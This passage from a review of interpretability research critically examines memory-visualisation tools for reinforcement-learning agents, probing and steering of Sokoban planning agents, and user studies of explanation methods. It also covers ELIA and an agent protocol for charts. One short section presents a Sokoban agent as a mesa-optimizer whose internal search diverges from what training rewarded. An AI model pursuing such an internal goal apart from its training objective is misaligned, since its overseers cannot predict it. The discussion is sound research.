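Dimension A seems to record something that happened at the fourth step, but ranking by activation puts it last. C ranks first, although it never changes and so can't record any event. Jaunet and colleagues describe activation as a way to find the dimensions most involved in decisions. They argue that modern training methods make strong activation in an unused dimension very unlikely. Even if C is used, its contribution to each action's score is the same at every step, so it can't explain why the agent turned at one moment and not at another.

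Timelines below the heatmap serve the same purpose as the part-of-speech annotations in LSTMVis. The simulator has the position of every object, so the software can compute whether an item is in view, at what angle, and when the agent picks one up, as well as the agent's health and how much its direction has varied over three steps. The analyst can drag any of these curves onto the heatmap to compare it with a dimension. Other linked views show the agent's image with an optional saliency map, its path on a top-down map, and a t-SNE projection with a dot for the hidden state at each step. Circling a cluster of dots or brushing part of the path selects the matching columns of the heatmap.

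One timeline needs care. It scores the ambiguity of a decision as 1 − *V*, where *V* is the variance of the action probabilities, and Jaunet and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1. With five actions the average probability is always 0.2. If the agent is certain, one probability is 1 and the others are 0, so

*V* = (0.8² + 4 × 0.2²)/5 = 0.16.

The score therefore can't fall below 0.84. An even choice between two actions scores 0.94, which looks close to complete uncertainty even though the agent has ruled out three of its five actions. The score still ranks an agent's decisions correctly by variance. Dividing *V* by 0.16 before subtracting it from 1 would make the score range from 0 to 1, and the even two-way choice would score 0.625.

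### What three experts saw in the memory

Three researchers from two laboratories watched a ten-minute demonstration, and then each explored recorded episodes for 35 minutes. One of them had designed the model and the task, and was the main collaborator on the tool.

This expert noticed two dimensions that were blue while the agent looked for the last item and mostly grey earlier in the episode. He called them flags, meaning dimensions that store a yes-or-no fact, and suggested they recorded whether the agent had the health pack. However, they became active four steps before the agent picked it up, so they might instead have responded to the approaching pack or marked the switch to a new target.

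He also saw the agent enter the same dead end twice, each time turning right until it faced the other way. He concluded that the memory didn't contain the dead end. But the hidden state could have contained it without the policy using it, and that would look the same on the screen.

The second expert found a dimension that became active when the agent first saw the health pack and stayed active until it had collected both the pack and the red armour. He interpreted this dimension as a flag for having seen the pack. In another episode, the agent passed the soul-sphere before it was due to collect it. The saliency map stayed dark at that point and the memory hardly changed, but both responded when the agent met the sphere again after collecting the other three items.

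The third expert's interpretation of one dimension depended on the episode he was looking at. In the first episode, which began with the red armour in view, the dimension was blue until the green armour came into view and orange from then on, so he guessed that it recorded whether the agent had seen the green armour. In the second, which began with no armour in view, the dimension started grey, so he revised his guess to whether the agent had seen an armour of either colour. He then noticed that the dimension stayed orange after the agent had collected the green armour, even with the red one in view, and added that it also recorded the collection.

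Looking at more episodes improved the description but also made it so flexible that it could fit almost anything. A stricter test would be to set the dimension to its orange value at the start of an episode and see whether the agent ignores the green armour and searches for the red one. DRLViz doesn't support such edits. Jaunet and colleagues say that the tool may not be able to confirm or refute the experts' ideas, which others would have to study by other means.

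All three experts found the t-SNE projection the most useful view. The third expert circled a cluster that ran from the start of an episode until the green armour came into view, which he interpreted as the goal of finding that armour. But as on the maps of Atari agents, such a cluster may just be one stretch of play, and a recurrent memory makes this more likely because each hidden state is partly a copy of the last. Suppose each dimension of the hidden state keeps 90% of its value at every step and adds random noise. The correlation between its values would be 0.9 at one step apart, 0.59 at five steps and less than 0.01 at 50 steps. The closest neighbours of each state would usually be the states just before and after it, so t-SNE would draw continuous stretches of time as strings or clusters even if the states encoded no goal.

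The agent's memory changes less smoothly than this, since some dimensions change drastically from one step to the next. A sudden jump when an item comes into view is more informative than the cluster itself. The evidence would be even stronger if states from the search for the green armour clustered together across many episodes with different layouts.

The experts agreed that the agent works on one item at a time, and that it stores which items it has collected but not where it has seen the others. To test the second claim, researchers could move an item after the agent has seen it and turned away. An agent that had stored the position would go to the item's old position.

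### Removing half of the memory

Jaunet and colleagues edited the memory in a separate experiment. They used an easier ViZDoom task, in which the agent survives by collecting health packs and avoiding poison, and a larger hidden state of 512 dimensions. They ranked the dimensions by activation and set the lower half to zero. They averaged the results over 100 episodes.

| Memory | Steps survived | Health packs | Poison | Health |
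|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 dimensions | 503.98 | 37.56 | 4.28 | 81.47 |
| Most active 256 | 493.92 | 37.88 | 4.66 | 81.61 |

Without the 256 least active dimensions of its memory, the agent survived 2% fewer steps and did about as well on the other measures. Judging by average scores, it can do without those dimensions on this task, but averages can hide changes in behaviour. Jaunet and colleagues mention that agents with reduced memories could hesitate, run in circles or bump into walls where the full memory would have prevented it.

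The result doesn't show that activation is a good way to find the important dimensions. The published comparison has no results for a random half of the memory, or for the least active half alone. If several dimensions store the same facts, any half might be enough. The task may also need little memory. If episodes had the same 525-step limit as in the four-item task, both versions were close to the maximum. Zeroing a dimension removes what it computes from the current image as well as anything it has stored, so even a large drop in performance wouldn't have shown that the agent relies on remembering.

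### A robot arm with a marble maze

An agent can also need memory when the whole scene is visible, because a single image of a rolling ball shows where it is but not how fast it is moving. *DynamicsExplorer* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that controls a robot arm, tilting a circular maze to roll a ball through gates to the centre. An LSTM with 256 hidden dimensions receives features of the camera image at every frame, and the policy chooses one of four tilts or does nothing.

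Training on a real robot would be too slow and risky, so the agent learned in a simulator with one fixed friction value. Friction would be different on a real maze, so the team tested how the agent coped in simulation with ten friction values and 12 starting positions, for up to 400 frames each.

DynamicsExplorer groups the ball's paths by shape and draws each group over the maze, next to a linked chart of friction, distance, time and speed. Two kinds of failure stood out. The ball tended to get stuck in an outer ring when friction was high and to roll past a gate when friction was low. It rolled past a gate mainly when it started at the top right, which surprised the expert who had developed the model.

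The expert could then retrain the agent on that starting position alone. The overshooting disappeared from the tests after 300 more training steps, compared with around 10,000 when the starting positions were random. The researchers measured this practical gain, but they tested the repair on the same friction values and positions, not on the real robot. The chart that led to the repair used only the ball's path and the simulator's settings, not the contents of the agent's memory.

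To display the memory, DynamicsExplorer applies PCA to the hidden states from all episodes and keeps enough components to cover 90% of the variance. This leaves fewer rows, ordered from the component that varies most to the one that varies least. To compute how much each component contributes to each action's score, the software sets all the other components to zero, converts the result back to the original dimensions and multiplies it by the output weights.

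For example, suppose a component has the value 2 and points along (0.6, 0.8) in a two-dimensional hidden state. If the weights for one action are (1, −0.5), the component contributes 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 to that action's score. If the weights are (0.8, −0.6), it contributes nothing, even if its row is bright. The contribution is a better guide to the current action than DRLViz's activation criterion, but it leaves out the component's effect on later hidden states. Information the agent is storing for later can therefore have a contribution of zero until the agent needs it.

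The analyst can also select a pattern in a few rows and search every episode for it. The search allows for differences in speed, so the pattern 0, 1, 0 matches the middle of 5, 0, 1, 1, 0, 5 perfectly, with the 1 stretched over two steps. In one case, the team compared an overshooting episode with the same episode after retraining. The memories were nearly identical until just before the ball reached the gate, when several components diverged. A search for the overshooting pattern returned six episodes, and in all of them the ball rolled past the same gate.

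He and colleagues take this as confirmation that the pattern contributed to the failure, but the evidence is weaker than that. A ball about to overshoot a gate is in a particular place and moving fast, so the images are alike, and the hidden states would be alike even if those states had no influence on the outcome. Replacing the diverging components with their values from a successful episode would test the claim, and the team lists such direct edits as future work.

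They acknowledge other limits. They found two components linked to the ball's position and the maze's tilt near one gate, but couldn't extend the finding to the rest of the maze. The display also omits the LSTM's cell state, which holds the network's long-term memory.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present DRLIVE, a system for analysing both the hidden and cell states of recurrent agents that play Atari games. It summarises long episodes, ranks the memory cells by several metrics so that analysts can start with the most promising ones, and lets them perturb the agent's input to see what a cell has captured. Because perturbing the input is an intervention, it can show that a cell responds to an object on the screen, but an analyst has to change the cell itself to show that the agent's actions depend on it.

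### Probing a Sokoban agent for its plans

Researchers have made such changes to agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The whole board is visible, so the agent doesn't need memory for unseen objects, but it can use memory to work out a plan and store it.

The agents have an architecture called DRC, with three recurrent layers that each run three times before every move. Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. Training was model-free, meaning that the agents were given no model of how their moves change the board and no procedure for searching through moves. DRC agents nevertheless solve more levels if they get extra time before the first move, which suggests that they plan.

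Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan with linear probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a known property from inner representations. A lack of labels had been a problem in earlier work on agents. Bush and colleagues labeled each episode after it ended. For every square at every step, they recorded the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, or "never" if it wouldn't. A second set of labels recorded the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square.

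For each of the five classes *k*, the probe computes a score **w**ₖ · **g** from the square's 32 numbers **g**, then picks the class with the highest score. With only 160 weights, it can't compute much by itself. As a control, the team trained the same kind of probe on the visible board instead of the memory, and it did far worse. The memory therefore contains information about future moves that a simple classifier can't get from the board.

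The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and a route sometimes changes when a wall blocks the first attempt. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the predictions became more accurate with each round of computation, even though nothing on the board had moved.

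They then tested whether the agent follows this plan. They designed levels with a short and a long route and added the probe's vector for a class to the memory at chosen squares:

**g** ← **g** + **w**ₖ.

They added a vector representing "never" to the agent's activations for the short route, and a vector representing a direction to its activations for the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route, which it wouldn't normally take. For comparison, they also tried random vectors of similar length.

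| What the edit redirects | Layer | Probe vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent's own route | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The agent's own route | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box's route | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| A box's route | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors are an important control because they often worked too. Their success rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points for the agent's own route, so some of them must have redirected the agent much of the time. Disturbing the memory on the short route can apparently be enough to drive the agent off that route. The probe vectors still did much better in every layer, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the information the probes read.

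### Reading the plan from single channels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) also used probes on a recurrent agent, and found a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. They noticed that the agent sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels by hand instead of using probes, and found that many are directly readable. For example, a channel for "box moves right" is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. They call 59 of the channels path channels because they store parts of the plan. The other 37 mark things like the targets or the next move, or have no clear meaning.

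Their ablation avoids the main weaknesses of the DRLViz experiment. At each step they zeroed only what the chosen channels had carried over from the previous step, and let the network recompute those channels from the board and the remaining channels. This removed the stored information, but the channels could still respond to the current board. Ablating the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also ablated a random 37 of the path channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%. The number of channels therefore explains only about a third of the difference between the two groups.

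They then edited channels to change the agent's next action and counted how often this worked over 10,000 moves.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that pool the next action | 99.7% |
| Channels for box movements | 86.3% |
| Channels for agent movements | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movements | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movements | 20.7% |

The first row is unsurprising, because the final layers read the action from those channels. The agent-movement channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive representation and not a causal one, since a probe also gives weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The results for agent movements fit this conclusion. For box movements, though, the gap is under four points,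 each figure has a margin of error of more than two points, and Bush and colleagues' edits show that probe vectors can redirect whole routes.

Because the channels were readable, the team could also study the weights between them. Some weights extend a route by one square in its current direction, and weaker ones turn it. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the route and erase it. Where two routes compete, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only one route stays active. When the researchers cut the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 enabled an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level.

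Some channels store moves well in advance. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second move, and the matching short-term channel becomes active only after the first box has passed. A display of a single time step would show two contradictory arrows on the same square. An analyst has to follow both channels over time to see that the arrows belong to different stages of the plan.

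The team presents the agent as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search. Training penalized every step, but the path channels don't encode the length of a route. The agent usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes, which it wouldn't do if it compared their lengths. The experiment shows a difference between what training rewarded and how the agent chooses, but whether the agent is pursuing a goal depends on how strictly one defines the term.

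These results depend heavily on the architecture. Each position in a DRC agent's memory corresponds to a square of the board, whereas the 128 dimensions of the ViZDoom agent's memory have no such layout. The main patterns also appeared in four other networks that the team trained. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a Sokoban agent with a different architecture, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

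### From Sokoban to language models

Bush and colleagues see a parallel between their agent and DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning and sometimes stops to correct itself in its written reasoning. So far the parallel is only in behaviour. To establish that the mechanisms are also similar, researchers would need to find activations that predict what the model will do much later, follow them as the reasoning proceeds, and show that overwriting them changes the outcome in the expected way.

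Finding a plan is harder in a language model than in a Sokoban agent for two reasons. First, there is no fixed list of steps that a language model might be planning, whereas a square on the Sokoban board has only five possible labels. Second, a transformer can attend to the vectors of all its earlier tokens, including its own written reasoning, so a plan needn't be stored in one hidden state where an analyst could read or erase it.

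## Whether the explanations help people understand a model

The three experts who tried DRLViz had a favourite view and proposed meanings for several dimensions of the agent's memory. Nobody measured whether they could now predict the agent's behaviour, or tested whether their interpretations were right. An evaluation of such a system can address three separate questions:

- Do users like the system? Ratings and interviews can answer this.
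- Can users predict or debug the model better with it? This takes a task with known answers and a comparison group that works without the system.
- Are users' conclusions true of the model? This takes an intervention such as ablation, or a model with a known flaw.

A demonstration with a few experts can show only roughly whether people like a tool, because the experts have often helped to design it. It can also show that someone formed a hypothesis with the tool. It can't show that the tool improves understanding without a comparison group, and even if the experts agree, the same chart may have misled all of them.

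People can predict a model's answers correctly and still be wrong about why it gives them. For example, someone might predict that a classifier will answer "wolf" whenever a photograph contains snow, and conclude that it detects snow, when it responds to any bright background.

### How researchers have evaluated the systems

La Rosa and colleagues recorded how the developers of the 67 systems in their survey had evaluated them. Some systems appear in more than one row.

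| Evaluation | What it involves | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Usage scenario | The developers work through an example themselves | 31 |
| Case study | Experts use the system, and the paper describes what they found | 24 |
| User study with feedback | Participants do set tasks and comment on the system | 16 |
| Case study with feedback | Participants explore a realistic case and comment | 11 |
| Quantitative user study | Participants use the system, and the paper reports numbers | 5 |

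For 24 systems, the developers' own usage scenario was the only evaluation. Even the five quantitative studies relied on questionnaires, which can measure either opinions or performance.

Outsiders could rarely fill the gap, because 42 of the systems had neither code nor a demonstration. The survey team tried the 23 with public code and found 19 of them easy to use. They recommend benchmarks with fixed data and tasks, so researchers can compare systems directly.

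### Data scientists who trusted the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted errors in a dataset to see whether professionals would notice them. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicts from 1994 US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Six participants had a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per input and can be read directly. The other five had a more complex model with charts from SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides each prediction among the inputs.

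The researchers based six problems on interviews about everyday work. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. The charts then showed a spike at 38, but only four of the 11 participants were suspicious. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one participant noticed that three categories of federal employee were duplicates.

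On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, even though any mention of confusion or a need for more testing counted as identifying one. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

In a follow-up survey, 197 people with machine learning experience saw either the real charts or charts with rearranged labels, which made the least important inputs look the most important. The false charts lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but made no significant difference to how reasonable they found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Across the whole survey, only 18.3% rated the model's readiness as low.

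Neither part of the research had a group without charts, so the results can't show whether the tools helped overall. They do show that professionals can be confident when they are wrong. Charts of unnamed hidden units are presumably harder to question than the charts in these tools, which displayed the effects of named inputs such as age.

Participants read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, and with less effort. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners. Of these, 18 used inherently interpretable models, the category that includes GAMs, and half of those 18 also used post-hoc methods.

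### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people notice an image classifier's mistakes, using 19 studies with 50 online participants each. The studies covered Grad-CAM and three classifiers designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare regions with patches from training photographs.

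In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the correct class, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers hid the class names and used photographs of bird species so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct class picked, model right | Correct class picked, model wrong |
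|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. When the model was wrong, participants who saw Grad-CAM's maps identified the correct species about as often as they would have by guessing.

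The maps may still have represented the model accurately. Participants also guessed which of the four classes the model had chosen, and with Grad-CAM they were right 53.6% of the time even when the model was wrong. This suggests they had learned something about the model without learning about the bird. A faithful explanation of a classifier's confident mistake may make the mistake look convincing.

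Participants could also like a method without performing well with it. They rated their understanding of the methods at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, but lowered this to 3.5 once they had seen their scores. They said they would give up the explanations only for a model that was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk settings, or 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides the activation values that ProtoPNet uses and requires people to give fine-grained ratings of vague concepts. The HIVE researchers had simplified the displays after pilot studies, partly because ProtoTree's full tree of 511 decisions overwhelmed people. HIVE's figures for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree may therefore not apply to the original displays. The objection matters less for Grad-CAM, whose display did not need to be simplified.

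### Predicting what a classifier will do

In HIVE, participants had the explanations in front of them during the test. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, took them away. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and saliency maps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps, and did this three times. This prevents a map from simply giving away the answer. The score for a method is

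utility = *P*(correct prediction after training with maps) / *P*(correct prediction after training without maps),

combined over the three rounds. A score above 1 means that the maps helped. Another group saw maps of conspicuous image regions that had nothing to do with the classifier, in case any map would make people pay more attention.

The study had 1,150 participants and three pairs of classes. One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. Another separated two families of leaves that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. The third often confused two species of fox, and half of the images were ones it had misclassified.

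| Maps | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13\* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11\* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20\* | 1.13\* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22\* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34\* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

\* Significantly better than no maps.

On the husky images, Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from about 62% to 82%, while the maps unrelated to the classifier gave no such benefit. This is some of the best evidence that an explanation can help people understand a classifier, although no method helped on the fox images.

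Colin and colleagues suggest that saliency maps show which parts of an image a classifier relies on, but not which features of those parts matter. A highlighted background is easy to interpret, but a highlighted ear could mean that the ear's shape, width or colour matters. The maps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked similar in both classes, which fits this explanation. It is still tentative because the evidence comes from only three pairs of classes, which also differed in other ways.

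Developers can't replace such experiments with a standard automatic test. Colin and colleagues measured how quickly the classifier's score dropped as software deleted the pixels that each map ranked highest. Maps that did well on this test were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less so.

Researchers still use both kinds of study. In *VisionLogic* (2025), participants studied explanations of a vision model and then tried to predict its decisions. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) gave 24 people interactive explanations of a bird classifier, including one that let them edit the photograph and watch the prediction change. The explanations were mock-ups, which made the displays easier to control, but the study can't test whether users reach true conclusions about a real model. For *SketchXplain* (2026), 19 people thought aloud while identifying facial expressions from photographs,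 sketches and saliency maps. This can show whether a sketch conveys an expression, but not whether people could predict the classifier's output.

### Written explanations for beginners

Most displays of a language model's internals are for specialists. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application that tries to make such displays accessible by having a second model explain each chart in writing. ELIA has three pages about OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. One shows a heatmap of how much each input token influenced each output token. Another places the user's prompt on a three-dimensional PCA map among typical tasks, such as translation. The third shows a graph of sparse features, similar to Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs.

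Eighteen computer science undergraduates, mostly with little or moderate experience with language models, used all three pages for about an hour. They rated each page and answered three multiple-choice questions about it. Novices answered 95% correctly, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score, which they interpret as a sign that the system lowered the barriers for beginners.

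The scores are too close to the maximum to support a strong conclusion. Almost everyone could answer the nine questions, so they won't separate beginners from experts, whether or not the explanations help. No group saw the charts without the written text, and participants often relied on the person running the session for context.

In interviews, novices said they liked charts they could explore, especially the PCA map and a view that isolates the connections of one chosen feature. They found the static heatmap confusing and the full graph overwhelming, and asked for summaries and tooltips.

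ELIA also checks its own text by splitting it into claims and comparing them with the data behind the chart. Across all the tests, 628 of 667 claims (94%) passed. However, the model that wrote the text also judges its abstract claims. In one example, it approved a claim that early layers handle the basic elements of the input, on the grounds that this is a "well-established general principle", which is no evidence about this particular prompt.

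Checking the text against the chart also can't show whether the chart is right about the model. To test this, Eidt and Feldhus removed the features and paths the graph had identified, and the output probabilities changed much more than when they removed random ones.

### Interfaces for AI agents

AI agents could do some of the analysis themselves, but they have trouble operating charts designed for people. To select points on a scatter plot, an agent working from screenshots has to estimate their positions and simulate dragging a mouse. Stähle, Gyarmati and colleagues (2026), in *VACP*, propose the Visual Analytics Context Protocol, which lets an agent work with the interface in three steps:

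1. The agent requests a structured description of the current charts, selections and links between views.
2. It requests a list of the available actions, such as filtering by year, with the permitted values.
3. It sends a command, and the software checks it, carries it out and returns the new state or an error message.

The agent can also query the data behind a chart. Developers needed about 40 lines of code to add the protocol to charts written in standard charting languages, but 395 for a custom chart. Many systems for inspecting neural networks use custom charts.

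The researchers tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 15 tasks across five interfaces, with three runs per task. Depending on the model, agents that had only screenshots and the page's code succeeded in 28% to 73% of runs. Agents that had only the protocol succeeded in 97%. Seven people, six of them experts, completed 85.7% of the tasks, but they worked from an earlier, sometimes ambiguous version of the instructions, so the comparison with the agents isn't exact. Newer models may do better from screenshots.

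The tasks were simple, such as finding a country on a chart of health statistics, and none of the five interfaces explains a model. The 97% therefore shows that agents can operate charts reliably, not that they can work out why a network made a mistake.

A machine analyst could still help with scale. DECODE's experts could sort only a small share of the features by hand, but a machine analyst could read the passages for all of them. It could also repeat a search across thousands of episodes or rerun every projection with different settings.

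Having an agent read a misleading display would not correct it. An agent that reads the exact coordinates of a t-SNE map still can't recover the distances that t-SNE discarded. It also couldn't run an ablation in a system that only lets users browse recorded data. Agents also make their own assumptions. In one test, GPT-5.2 used a particular statistical definition of an outlier and missed a second data point. Even when an agent answers correctly, the person who reads the answer may not understand the model.

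### When a tool only promises hypotheses

Developers of exploratory tools can reply that these tests are too demanding, because a display is meant to suggest ideas that researchers can then test with other experiments. This is a reasonable division of labour. CNNVis and DQNViz both led to changes that the researchers then measured, and if an idea passes a test, it doesn't matter that the chart that suggested it was unreliable.

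The more modest claim still needs evidence that the tool helps people form better hypotheses than a simpler method would, such as a ranked list of images or a search. A successful example can't provide that evidence, because papers rarely mention how many other hypotheses failed.

Suppose one team uses a tool and forms 20 hypotheses, five of which survive testing. A second team spends the same time with a ranked list and forms eight, four of which survive. The first team has one more true finding, but also 11 more false leads. If each test takes two hours, the first team spends 40 hours on testing and the second 16. The tool may be worth using when each test is an ablation that takes seconds, but not when each test requires retraining a model.

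A fair comparison would therefore assign people at random to the tool or the simpler method, give them equal time, and count both the hypotheses that survive testing and those that fail. Researchers who planted flaws could also count the ones people miss. Greydanus and colleagues already had suitable models, their Atari agents that read the answer from extra pixels, and Kaur and colleagues had a suitable dataset.

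The reply also depends on users treating what they see as a hypothesis. Many of Kaur and colleagues' participants took the charts at face value, and some invented explanations for the odd parts. A study of an exploratory tool should also record how often users test what they noticed, and whether they change their minds when the test contradicts them.
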